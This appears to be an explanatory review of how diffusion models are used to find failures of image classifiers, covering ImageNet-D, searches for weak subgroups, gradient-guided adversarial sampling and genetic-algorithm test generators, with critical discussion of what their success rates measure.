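A test that a model passes 95% of the time is a poor way to find its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the images that all four of their surrogate models misclassified. Surrogates stand in for the models that people will test later. Three were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and the fourth was ResNet-50. People then checked the remaining images, because all four models would also misclassify an image that doesn't show its class.

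Graduate students first checked for images that were invalid, were of poor quality or showed more than one class. Paid online workers then judged a sample, answering for each image whether they could recognise the intended object and whether what was shown could be used as that object, so a chair made of an odd material would still count as a chair. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed hidden control questions. The remaining 679 workers reached 91.09% agreement. The final benchmark has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background.

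ResNet-101 scored 12.64% on it. This figure can't be read as an error rate of 87% in use. If $S$ is the set of images that all four surrogates got wrong, a classifier's error rate over the whole pool of generated images is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid S) + P(\bar S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid \bar S)$$

where $\bar S$ is the rest of the pool. ImageNet-D measures only $P(\text{wrong}\mid S)$. Since CLIP ViT-L/14 got about 95% of the pool right, and $S$ contains only images it got wrong, $S$ can be no more than about 5% of the pool. ResNet-101's failures there would add at most four or five percentage points to its error rate on the pool. CLIP ViT-L/14 itself must score zero on ImageNet-D, because its own errors helped to select the images. Nor does the full pool resemble ordinary use, since a bench in a swimming pool counts for as much as a bench in a park.

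Zhang and colleagues also applied the four-surrogate rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three models not used in the selection. LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models.

| Model under test | ImageNet | ImageNet photographs that all four surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVa | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
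| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

All three did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D, so selection can produce a drop this large without unusual backgrounds or materials. The comparison is somewhat skewed, because many of the photographs have wrong labels, which make accuracy on them look lower. When Guo applied the selection rule to ImageNet's validation set, 10.8% of the images passed and 41.4% of those were mislabelled. ImageNet-D should contain far fewer label errors, since people checked its images after the selection, but Guo audited the released images of two other benchmarks, not ImageNet-D's.

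The vision-language models' scores are not directly comparable with the classifiers' scores, because Zhang and colleagues gave the vision-language models only two names to choose from, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated highest. Guessing would yield 50%, so LLaVa's 49.65% is no better than chance. A classifier choosing from a long list of classes would score close to zero by guessing.

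ImageNet-D shows that failures transfer from one model to another. As Zhang and colleagues increased the number of surrogates from one to eight, the accuracy of the three models in the table kept falling, though more slowly after four. A tester can thus build a hard test for a model that doesn't exist yet. But these three models aren't fully independent of the surrogates. CLIP ViT-B/16 belongs to the same family as three of the surrogates, and LLaVa uses the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. Two ImageNet classifiers of other designs, VGG19 and ViT-L/16, are better evidence of transfer. They scored 10.28% and 9.27%, both more than 50 points below their ImageNet results.

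Transfer doesn't establish why the models fail. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, further on generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, and its score on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.86%. Training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet's real photographs, the two kinds of training gave much closer scores, 26.12% and 24.78% respectively. Much of the benefit was therefore specific to generated images, so some of the original failures may have been due more to how those images look than to objects being in unusual places.

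LLaVa-NeXT, the newest model that Zhang and colleagues tested, dates from early 2024, and its better version scored 72.9%. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that included newer models. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, they tried CLIP, BLIP2 and SigLIP2 on several sets of difficult images, including "natural language-induced adversarial examples", which a generator makes from prompts chosen to mislead classifiers. CLIP models lost much of their accuracy on these examples. Because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, this loss doesn't show how often the models would make mistakes in ordinary use either.

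### Searching for weak subgroups

A selected set contains hard images but doesn't explain what they have in common. Other methods look for a description under which a classifier fails unusually often. If $y$ is the class and $z$ the rest of the description, the tester wants a $z$ for which

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big)$$

The right-hand side is the failure rate for a plain prompt. Comparing the two rates avoids ImageNet-D's selection problem, because the tester makes new images for each description and counts the ones the classifier gets right as well as the ones it gets wrong.

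Wiles and colleagues derived the descriptions from the classifier's mistakes. They generated images of a class from a plain prompt, grouped the ones that ResNet-50 got wrong, and had a captioning model describe each group. They then generated new images from the captions and measured the failure rate again. Finally, they shortened the caption to find the part that mattered to the failures.

For flies, that part was "it is on a flower". Adding it raised the failure rate from 0.48% to 4.11%, and the share of flies that ResNet-50 classified as bees from 0.0014% to 0.72%, a factor of about 500. ResNet-50 classified crayfish "in a net" as chain-link fences 1.73% of the time, about 3,700 times as often as with the plain prompt. These factors are large because the starting rates are tiny. Imagen drew the wrong object in 1.45% of images for unambiguous prompts, which is more than ResNet-50's failure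 rate on plain prompts for any of the three classes, so someone has to look at the images before attributing failures this rare to the classifier.

The search can also miss stronger effects. It found that a green background made ResNet-50 more likely to mistake a Persian cat for a snow leopard, at a rate of 0.0032%. When Wiles and colleagues put the cat in snow by hand, the rate was five times higher. The plain prompt presumably produced few cats in snow, so no caption mentioned snow. The generator's biases also affect the rates. About 9% of the crayfish it produced were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature.

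Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, instead fixed the descriptions in advance to cover an operational design domain, the full range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. They varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background in images of minivans, which gave 18,720 combinations. To avoid testing them all, they used combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering. They chose 1,230 combinations so that every possible set of three values, such as orange, snowy and rear view, occurs at least once. This can still miss failures that need four or five particular values together.

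Metzen and colleagues made 16 images for each combination and ranked the combinations by the median of the classifier's error, $1-f(y\mid x)$, where $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. A few images that fail to show a minivan don't change the median much. If most of the 16 fail to show one, the method reports a weakness that doesn't exist, and they concede that only something like a human check could reliably catch this.

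Metzen and colleagues tested whether the method finds real weaknesses by altering a classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks so that it failed on one combination of colour, background and type of car. They then checked how high the search ranked that combination among 100. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 images per combination, the ranking was close to perfect. It was much worse with versions 2.0 and 2.1, which they attributed to images that followed the prompt less faithfully. ImageNet-D also used version 2.1.

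The search then found that ImageNet classifiers mistake some minivans for snowplows. For the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", the classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 images "snowplow". Changing only the colour, the size or the background didn't cause the error. Metzen and colleagues suggest it occurs because snowplows are more often orange and more often in snow, and a rear view would hide the plow. A search over descriptions of people found a more harmful error. For some descriptions of older African men, a classifier labelled up to a quarter of the images "ape".

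### What real photographs confirmed

Wiles and colleagues searched Google Images for 30 photographs each of ordinary flies, flies on flowers, ordinary crayfish and crayfish in nets. ResNet-50 mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees, but none of the ordinary flies. It mistook four of the crayfish in nets for chain-link fences, but none of the ordinary crayfish. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would still fall among the flies on flowers about one time in four. If nets made no difference, all four fence errors would fall among the crayfish in nets about one time in 18. The photographs therefore give some evidence that nets make the fence error more likely, and very little that flowers make the bee error more likely.

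For the orange minivans, Metzen and colleagues retrieved 16 matching real images from LAION-5B, a collection of pictures and captions from the web, and filtered them by hand. The classifiers labeled between six and eight of them as snowplows, so the confusion also happens with real photographs. However, the generated images were a poor guide to how often each model makes the mistake. ConvNeXt-B had labeled only 1% of the generated minivans as snowplows but misclassified six of the 16 real ones, nearly as many as VGG16, which had misclassified 25% of the generated ones. Sixteen hand-picked images can't establish a rate, but they undermine the conclusion that ConvNeXt-B almost never makes this mistake.

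Real photographs can also show that a tester has blamed the wrong feature. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) generated images from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of them right. A lack of food on the plates, rather than the grass, may have caused the errors, because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them and Stable Diffusion drew nearly all of its plates empty.

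To separate the two explanations, Vendrow and colleagues needed plates like ImageNet's. They used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for each class from its training photographs. The generator's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the vector $v$ that stands for the word:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This is the usual noise-prediction error, where $c(v)$ is an encoded prompt that contains the new word. On images generated with the word for "plate", the classifier's accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates in the grass and 6% for empty plates. Vendrow and colleagues then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the classifier's answers again suggested that the missing food was the problem. A few photographs are enough here because they are only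 used to choose between two explanations.

This result makes it harder to interpret every test that uses plain class names in its prompts, including ImageNet-D. If a classifier fails on a backpack in a wheat field, the background may have caused the failure, or the generator may have drawn a kind of backpack that ImageNet rarely contains. Testing the classifier on an image made without the wheat field in the prompt would help separate these causes, if the generator draws the same kind of backpack both times.

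### Changing one condition by degrees

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, combined learned class words with a way to adjust the strength of a condition. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, such as heavy snow or a cartoon style, they trained a small set of additional weights for Stable Diffusion 2.0. They add these weights to the original ones in a chosen amount $s$:

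$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method for training such additions with little compute. The additions stay off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, while the layout forms, so one starting noise gives roughly the same scene with more snow as $s$ increases. Unlike with a plain prompt, the tester can then compare images that differ mainly in the amount of snow, and can record a failure point, the smallest $s$ at which a classifier gets the image wrong.

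The robustness ranking of more than 40 classifiers sometimes depended on the strength of the change. One standard vision transformer was more robust than the models it was compared with when the painting style was slight, but less robust when it was strong. A test at a single strength would have missed this. Errors on snow increased gradually, whereas many errors on cartoon-style images appeared abruptly around $s=1.5$. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to classify the images as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. People might accept that answer too, in which case the errors are due to the labels.

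Strong settings can also erase the object, so the program filters the images. A filter that used CLIP to compare each image only with its class name removed 90% of the images that no longer showed their class, but also 36% of those that did. Many of the wrongly removed images were hard to classify, so removing them made ResNet-50 seem more robust than it was. Dünkel and colleagues added comparisons with the unaltered image, which cut the share of good images removed to 12%. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining images didn't show their class.

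Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs taken under unusual conditions. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images from that collection stayed around 95% accurate on the generated images up to a strength of 1.5. Its accuracy then fell, most of all in fog, but even at the highest strength it did better than on the real weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues think the real photographs are harder partly because they also differ in image quality and size. The generated weather may also obscure the objects less.

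## How can diffusion sampling be steered towards images that a classifier gets wrong?

ResNet-50 misclassified only about one in 200 of the flies that Wiles and colleagues generated from a plain prompt, so finding errors this way takes a lot of images. A tester who has the classifier's weights can work much faster by using them to compute a gradient, the direction in which to change an image so that the classifier's probability for a chosen wrong class rises fastest. Adding a little of this gradient during denoising can make the classifier get nearly every image wrong, but the images may no longer show a fly.

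### Dropping the limit on pixel changes

Researchers first applied such gradients to finished photographs. A classic adversarial example is a photograph $x$ plus a small change $\delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta)\neq h(x+\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where $f$ is again the classifier's answer and $h$ the label that people would give. For attacks of this type, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The limit also takes care of the label, because a change that people hardly notice can't turn a fly into a bee.

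The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps along the gradient and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. The resulting images rarely mislead classifiers other than the one used to compute the gradient. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) used PGD to make images against ResNet-50, which misclassified 99.4% of them. Eight other classifiers misclassified an average of 7.3% of them, compared with 5.7% of the unaltered photographs.

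An unrestricted adversarial example has no limit on pixel changes. It has to look natural and be misclassified, but it can have any pose, colour or background, and it need not start from a photograph. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes early methods, which searched the latent space of a GAN or recoloured photographs. Without the limit on pixel changes, the label is correct only if the generator has produced an image of the intended class.

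### Deriving the guidance from Bayes' rule

Let $p(x_t)$ be the probability of a noisy picture $x_t$, and $p(y\mid x_t)$ the probability that it shows class $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x_t\mid y)=\frac{p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)}{p(y)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term $\log p(y)$ doesn't depend on the picture, so it vanishes from the gradient, which leaves

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

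The first term on the right is the score, the direction in which the picture becomes more plausible. The diffusion network already supplies it, since the score equals $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which is the predicted noise rescaled and with its sign reversed. The second term is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol based classifier guidance on this sum to get clearer pictures of the right class. *Generative Models* calls the second term the "adversarial gradient" even when the aim is not to fool a classifier.

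To find failures, a tester wants a picture that shows $y$, say a mushroom, but that the model under test labels as some other class $\tilde y$. Dai and colleagues condition on both. If the two labels are independent once the picture is given, the same steps lead to

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y,\tilde y)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)+s\,\nabla\log p_f(\tilde y\mid x_t)$$

The generator provides the first term from its prompt or class label. The classifier under test provides the second, and $s$ sets its strength. In practice, the program only has to change the noise prediction at each step:

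$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla\log p_f(\tilde y\mid x_t)$$

Neither the classifier nor the denoiser needs retraining. After each adjustment based on the classifier, the denoiser treats whatever doesn't fit a plausible picture as noise and removes part of it. Crude speckle therefore tends to disappear, and Dai and colleagues think this is why some earlier methods needed adjustments so large that they damaged the picture.

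However, Dai and colleagues found that guidance had little effect in the early steps, because an ordinary classifier can't classify a picture that is mostly noise. By the later steps the layout has settled, so guidance can alter texture but hardly the scene. Their method, AdvDiff, partly makes up for this by generating the image several times. After each attempt, it computes the classifier's gradient on the finished picture and uses it to adjust the starting noise for the next one.

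AdvDiff used a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet to produce images that ResNet-50 misclassified 99.8% of the time, and each image took about nine seconds to generate. FID rose from 12.3 without guidance to 16.2 with it, so by that measure the images remained fairly close to ordinary ones.

### Other places to apply the gradient

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) changes the diffusion network's running estimate of the finished image. It leaves the main object mostly alone and alters less important areas, using a map of the regions that matter most to the classifier. Chen and colleagues report success rates near 100% against the top classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers hardened against small pixel changes. That hardening evidently doesn't protect them against changes of this type.

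Some methods start from a real photograph. DiffAttack, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), uses DDIM inversion to turn the photograph into a latent vector, then adjusts the vector until a classifier errs, while keeping the picture close to the original. ACA, a content-based attack, allows larger changes to what the photograph shows. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the denoising. It changes the code that Stable Diffusion's encoder produces, with a soft limit on the pixel changes, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. The resulting changes are smooth and broad instead of finely speckled, and they mislead other classifiers more often.

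*SD-NAE* alters the prompt. Its program keeps the starting noise $z$ fixed and adjusts the vector $\hat e$ that stands for one word, such as "broccoli":

$$\min_{\hat e}\;L\big(f(G(z,\hat e)),\tilde y\big)+\lambda R(\hat e,e)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $L$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong answer $\tilde y$, and $R$ penalises distance from the word's original vector $e$. Vendrow and colleagues also learned word vectors, but to reproduce a class's photographs rather than to cause errors.

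The experiment in *SD-NAE* has an unusually good control, because ResNet-50 labelled every image correctly before the optimisation. It used ten classes that people recognise easily and 20 starting noises for each. In 43.5% of the 200 runs, at least one of 20 optimisation steps produced an image that still showed its class but that the classifier got wrong. One weakness is that the researchers judged the class themselves. Adjusting the encoding of the whole prompt instead succeeded in 20% of runs, and adjusting the starting noise succeeded in 10%. The researchers suggest that the gradient weakens as it passes back through all the denoising steps, and that changes to a whole prompt are partly wasted on words unrelated to the class.

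A diffusion model can also be trained to produce images that a classifier gets wrong, without steering the sampling. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) ran PGD, an adversarial attack, on 60,000 handwritten digits and succeeded with 51,918 of them. They then trained a diffusion model on these altered digits with the original labels. The classifier's prediction differed from the requested label for 93.6% of 1,000 new digits generated by this model. For a generator trained on clean digits, the prediction matched the requested label 99.5% of the time, so the altered training data caused nearly all of the mismatches. The paper shows sample digits but has no human check of their labels.

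Beerens and colleagues also mixed clean and altered digits, and the error rate rose roughly in proportion to the altered share. A generator from an untrusted source could therefore make a classifier look worse than it is, even with plain prompts.

### How much of the success carries over

Collins and colleagues compared several of these methods on ImageNet classifiers. They steered all the images in the table against ResNet-50 and measured the percentage each classifier got wrong. For the third column, they averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of each image, which tends to cancel fine pixel patterns. The last column is the mean for eight other classifiers.

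| Method | Starts from | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, averaged over altered versions | Eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Photograph | 99.4 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| DiffAttack | Photograph | 92.5 | 73.9 | 41.6 |
| ACA | Photograph | 78.8 | 64.2 | 49.6 |
| AdvDiff's guidance | Noise | 99.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 |
| NatADiff | Noise | 96.9 | 85.7 | 51.8 |

AdvDiff's guidance looks almost perfect in the first column of results, but averaging removes nearly two-thirds of its success, and ResNet-50 is then wrong about as often as the other classifiers. Most of what the guidance added must therefore have been a fragile pattern, similar to PGD's. Collins and colleagues show that images made from the same noise with and without the guidance barely differ. They attribute this to the misclassified pictures that lie very close to almost every natural picture. The denoiser keeps the sample near natural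 pictures while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the nearest error, and an almost invisible change is the easiest way to do both. Researchers have known about that weakness since 2013, so a tester learns little from such an image about how the classifier handles unusual scenes.

The remaining third of errors may have little to do with guidance. The comparison includes a baseline for real photographs (5.7%) but none for images generated without guidance. Stable Diffusion 1.5 received only a class name as its prompt, and some class names are ambiguous ("Turnstile" is also the name of a band). When Collins and colleagues used AdvDiff's guidance to target ViT-H, a large transformer, the other classifiers still got 32% to 36% of the images wrong. Because the error rate hardly depends on which classifier the guidance targets, most of these errors probably come from the generator and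 its prompts.

Two other experiments support this. *SD-NAE* generated unguided images of 100 random ImageNet classes with a small version of Stable Diffusion, and ResNet-50 reached 90% accuracy on only 25 of the classes. Dai and colleagues generated AdvDiff's images from ImageNet class numbers instead of ambiguous words, and nine of twelve other classifiers got only 10% to 24% of them wrong. NatADiff's 51.8% is therefore better compared with roughly 30% than with 5.7%, though the effect would still be considerable.

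### When the classifier's gradient changes the label

The second gradient in the formula points towards anything that raises the probability of the wrong class, and with a good classifier the surest way to do that is to make the picture actually show that class. Only the first gradient keeps the picture true to its label. If a classifier labelled every image as people do, any picture it labelled "cat" would show a cat, and every success of the method would be a label change. As classifiers improve, label changes should therefore make up a larger share of the failures reported from guided sampling. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) likewise treats fidelity to the original and success against the classifier as conflicting aims.

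Stronger guidance can degrade the images without fooling the classifier more often. In *DPAC*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied AdvDiff's guidance to ResNet-50 at five strengths, with 1,300 images from 100 classes. At strength 1, the classifier gave the intended wrong answer for every image, and FID was 34.98. At strength 10, it still did so for every image, but FID rose to 69.37 and the images had corrupted colours and distorted shapes.

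They attribute the damage to the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along the score, because moving in that direction changes how plausible the picture is. If $w$ is the gradient and $q$ the score, their method keeps only

$$u=w-\frac{\langle w,q\rangle}{\langle q,q\rangle}\,q$$

which is the part at right angles to the score. At strength 10 this lowered FID to 44.89 and kept success at 99.6%. At strength 0.5, however, it cut success from 97.1% to 50.1%. Since the uncorrected guidance already succeeded every time at strength 1, a tester could avoid most of the damage by simply stopping there.

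FID also can't detect whether an image still shows the intended class. Lee and colleagues used the next class in ImageNet's list as the wrong answer, so the target for "tench" was "goldfish". If a tench turned into a well-drawn goldfish, the image would count as a success with excellent image quality.

NatADiff deliberately adds some of the wrong class to the picture. Collins and colleagues noticed that real photographs which classifiers get wrong often contain something typical of the wrong answer. ResNet-50 labels one photograph of a school bus "snowplow", and its gradient is concentrated on the bus and the snowbanks along the road. (Metzen and colleagues found the same confusion with orange minivans in snow.) The generator therefore receives two prompts, one with the true class and one with both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger". The noise prediction becomes

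$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\rho\,v_{\text{both}}-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g$$

Here $v_y$ and $v_{\text{both}}$ are the changes that the two prompts make to the unprompted prediction, $\omega$ and $\rho$ are their guidance scales, and $\mu$ sets the share of the mixed prompt. The gradient $g$, scaled to length 1, comes from the classifier's averaged output on several transformed copies of the estimated final picture. A pattern that works on only one copy contributes little to this average, so the guidance favours visible features. The program also adds noise back and repeats some steps, as RePaint does, which lets it correct distortions that the guidance introduces. Generating one image takes about 103 seconds.

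Automatic scores can be misleading when choosing $\mu$. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the average error rate of all nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, from 52.1% to 69.5%, and also improved FID and the Inception score. But some pictures showed both objects, and in others the wrong class had completely replaced the right one. Collins and colleagues settled on 0.2 after looking at the images.

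Image artefacts can also raise the success rate. When Collins and colleagues used ViT-H to steer NatADiff towards random wrong classes, the images had obvious artefacts and FID reached 88.0. Other classifiers got 66% to 74% of these images wrong, more than for the cleaner images steered against ResNet-50. Collins and colleagues say the artefacts inflated these rates.

### What people saw in the images

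Papers report human checks less often than success rates, and most of these checks are small. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out generated digits that had turned into another digit. The participants flagged 102 of 1,000 digits made by AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 made by an older GAN-based method. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels is easy to turn into another, so these rates are weak evidence about photographs.

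When 22 people classified 60 NatADiff images, they chose the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. At that rate, label changes can't explain most of the errors in the table. But the study used only 148 easily recognised classes. NatADiff can also choose a wrong class that resembles the true one, often a similar breed of dog, and most people couldn't check those labels.

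The percentages for the answers add up to 100%, so each person evidently gave one answer per image. Someone who saw a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper could answer "tiger", and the image would pass. A classifier that answered "toilet paper" would then be marked wrong, even though the image contains toilet paper.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) steers a diffusion model to alter X-rays so that a disease classifier gets them wrong, and asks clinicians whether the altered X-rays still have the same clinical interpretation. Medical images need expert judges because numerical measures of image similarity can't show whether a small change to a lung alters the diagnosis.

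### What a success rate measures

One image is enough to prove that a classifier has a weakness, provided that people agree on what the image shows. A success rate doesn't show how common the weakness is. Guided sampling draws pictures roughly in proportion to

$$p(x\mid y)\;p_f(\tilde y\mid x)^s$$

instead of $p(x\mid y)$, so it favours exactly the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, however rare they are. The rate then depends on how hard the tester pushes. In a trial with 50 images per setting, NatADiff succeeded against ResNet-50 38% of the time at $s=20$ and 96% of the time at $s=200$.

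The same trial shows how guided images can help to compare classifiers. At $s=50$ the success rate was 62% against ResNet-50, 70% against Inception-v3 and 38% against ViT-H. The guidance was equally strong for each classifier because the gradient always has length 1. The gap between ViT-H and the other two is unlikely to be chance. At $s=200$ the rates were 96%, 96% and 86%, which makes the classifiers harder to tell apart.

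To compare classifiers, the tester has to steer a separate set of images against each one. ResNet-50 misclassified 96.9% of the images steered against it, and ViT-H misclassified only 36.8% of the same images, but much of this gap exists because ResNet-50 was the target. Steering with gradients therefore requires the weights of every classifier in the comparison. Without them, the tester has to search by trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm.

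## How do automated test generators search a diffusion model for failures?

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, drops the weakest, and makes new ones by mixing and altering the rest. To use one on a diffusion model, a tester must be able to set the model's starting noise, but needs only the class probabilities from the classifier. Maryam and colleagues were the first to build such a test generator for image classifiers around Stable Diffusion. They ran the same search on GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), so their study also compares the diffusion model with these older generators.

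### One round of the search

The search begins with a seed, which is a sheet of starting noise (16,384 numbers) and a prompt that names a class. Stable Diffusion turns the seed into a picture. If the classifier's answer differs from the class in the prompt, the program drops the seed, so the model under test itself decides which seeds are sound. From each remaining seed, the program makes 25 slightly altered copies and gives each copy's picture $x$ a fitness score:

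$$\text{fitness}(x) = p_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}\,p_i(x)$$

Here $y$ is the expected class and $p_i(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $i$. A score near 1 means that the classifier assigns almost all of the probability to the expected class, and a score near 0 means that another class is about equally probable. If the score is negative, another class is more probable than the expected one and the program reports a failure, so the search looks for low scores.

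In each round the program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and replaces the other 15 with offspring. To make one, it picks two of the ten at random, cuts both lists of numbers at the same random point, and joins the first part of one list to the second part of the other. This is called crossover. It then mutates the result by adding noise:

$$z' = z+\delta\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

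The step $\delta$ starts small, doubles after every round that leaves the best score unchanged, and returns to its starting value once the score improves. If a number falls outside the range the generator normally receives, the program sets it to the nearest limit. The search stops at the first failure or after 250 rounds.

In an invented example, one round uses four numbers instead of 16,384, a population of four and $\delta=0.1$. The expected class is pizza. The classifier gives the seed's picture a probability of 0.80 for pizza and 0.10 for trifle, a layered dessert, so the seed's score is $0.80-0.10=0.70$.

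| Copy | Latent vector | Pizza | Trifle | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.58, −1.25, 0.24, 1.01) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| B | (0.41, −1.10, 0.33, 0.85) | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| C | (0.47, −1.31, 0.45, 0.92) | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| D | (0.62, −1.18, 0.21, 0.79) | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

The program keeps C and A. Crossover joins A's first two numbers to C's last two, which gives (0.58, −1.25, 0.45, 0.92), and mutation changes this to (0.61, −1.34, 0.51, 1.03). Suppose the classifier gives the new picture 0.41 for pizza and 0.46 for trifle. The score is then 0.41 − 0.46 = −0.05, so the program saves the picture and stops, although the score doesn't measure whether the picture still shows a pizza.

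### From reported failures to usable ones

Maryam and colleagues tried five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". They adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to each task with LoRA. They gave every generator 100 seeds per task and ran each search with two starting step sizes, one ten times as large as the other. Noise values lie between roughly −5 and 5, so for Stable Diffusion the steps are about 0.001 and 0.01.

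Then 364 people looked at the reported failures, two for each picture. They chose a class from a list or answered that the picture showed nothing of the right kind. A picture counted as valid only if both people gave it a class.

The paper reports the result of each stage as a percentage of the count from the stage before. For the diffusion model on MNIST with the small step, the classifier accepted 87 of the 100 seeds, and the search found failures for 50.57% of those, or 44. People accepted 45.45% of the 44 as digits, or 20, and 30% of the 20 still showed the original digit, which leaves 6 usable failures out of the 44 reported. The table gives all the results in this form.

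| Task | Starting step | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 44 |
| MNIST | Large | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | Small | 7 of 33 | 5 of 36 | 15 of 66 |
| SVHN | Large | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 5 of 32 | 4 of 46 | 29 of 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bear | Small | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 39 of 86 |
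| Teddy bear | Large | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | Small | 21 of 25 | 36 of 87 | 65 of 71 |
| Pizza | Large | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model produced the most usable failures on CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet classes at either step size. The paper's text gives its advantage over the GAN on CIFAR-10 as up to 32 times, but the counts, 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, give a ratio of about seven. The GAN did better on digits with the large step size.

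With the diffusion model, a larger step cut the average search for a pizza failure from 84 rounds to 13. The usable share of that model's failures changed little on four of the five tasks, but on house numbers it fell from 15 of 66 to 4 of 95, far more than chance would explain. The house-number result is an exception to Maryam and colleagues' conclusion that a larger step speeds up the search without making the images worse.

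Some labels may have disappeared because the program generates the mutated copies at a lower guidance scale than the seeds. A copy could therefore lose its class even if mutation had hardly changed its noise. Regenerating the unmutated seeds at the lower scale would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such control.

### Why pizza kept its label more often than the teddy bear

With the small step, 92% of the diffusion model's pizza failures were usable, compared with 45% of its teddy-bear failures. People recognised a real object in 79 of the 86 teddy-bear pictures, but in about half of those 79 it was no longer a teddy bear, so poor picture quality doesn't explain the gap. The VAE and the GAN also kept the label in a larger share of valid pizza pictures than valid teddy-bear pictures at both step sizes, so the way Stable Diffusion was adapted can't be the only cause.

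The paper doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that a pizza can change a lot before people call it something else. A pizza with strange toppings is still a pizza, but a teddy bear with a longer muzzle or different ears may look like a toy dog. The questionnaire may also have contributed. For ImageNet pictures, people chose between the expected class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, "another real-world object" and no real-world object. These options suggested the classifier's own wrong answers to assessors, and anyone who saw a teddy bear next to another object had to choose one.

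The same list makes it easier for an ImageNet picture to count as valid, because it can show any recognisable object, while an MNIST picture has to show a digit. The validity rates for the two datasets therefore aren't comparable. Two classes out of 1,000 are also too few to show whether the pizza or the teddy bear is more typical.

### The cost of a usable failure

Stable Diffusion took between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds to draw a picture on the graphics card used in the study. The VAEs took 0.3 to 12 milliseconds, and the GANs took 0.7 to 21 milliseconds. The program scores 25 pictures in each round. With the large step, the diffusion model needed an average of 12.5 rounds per pizza seed, which takes about ten minutes if the program draws the pictures one after another. The GAN needed 48 rounds, but these take only 25 seconds.

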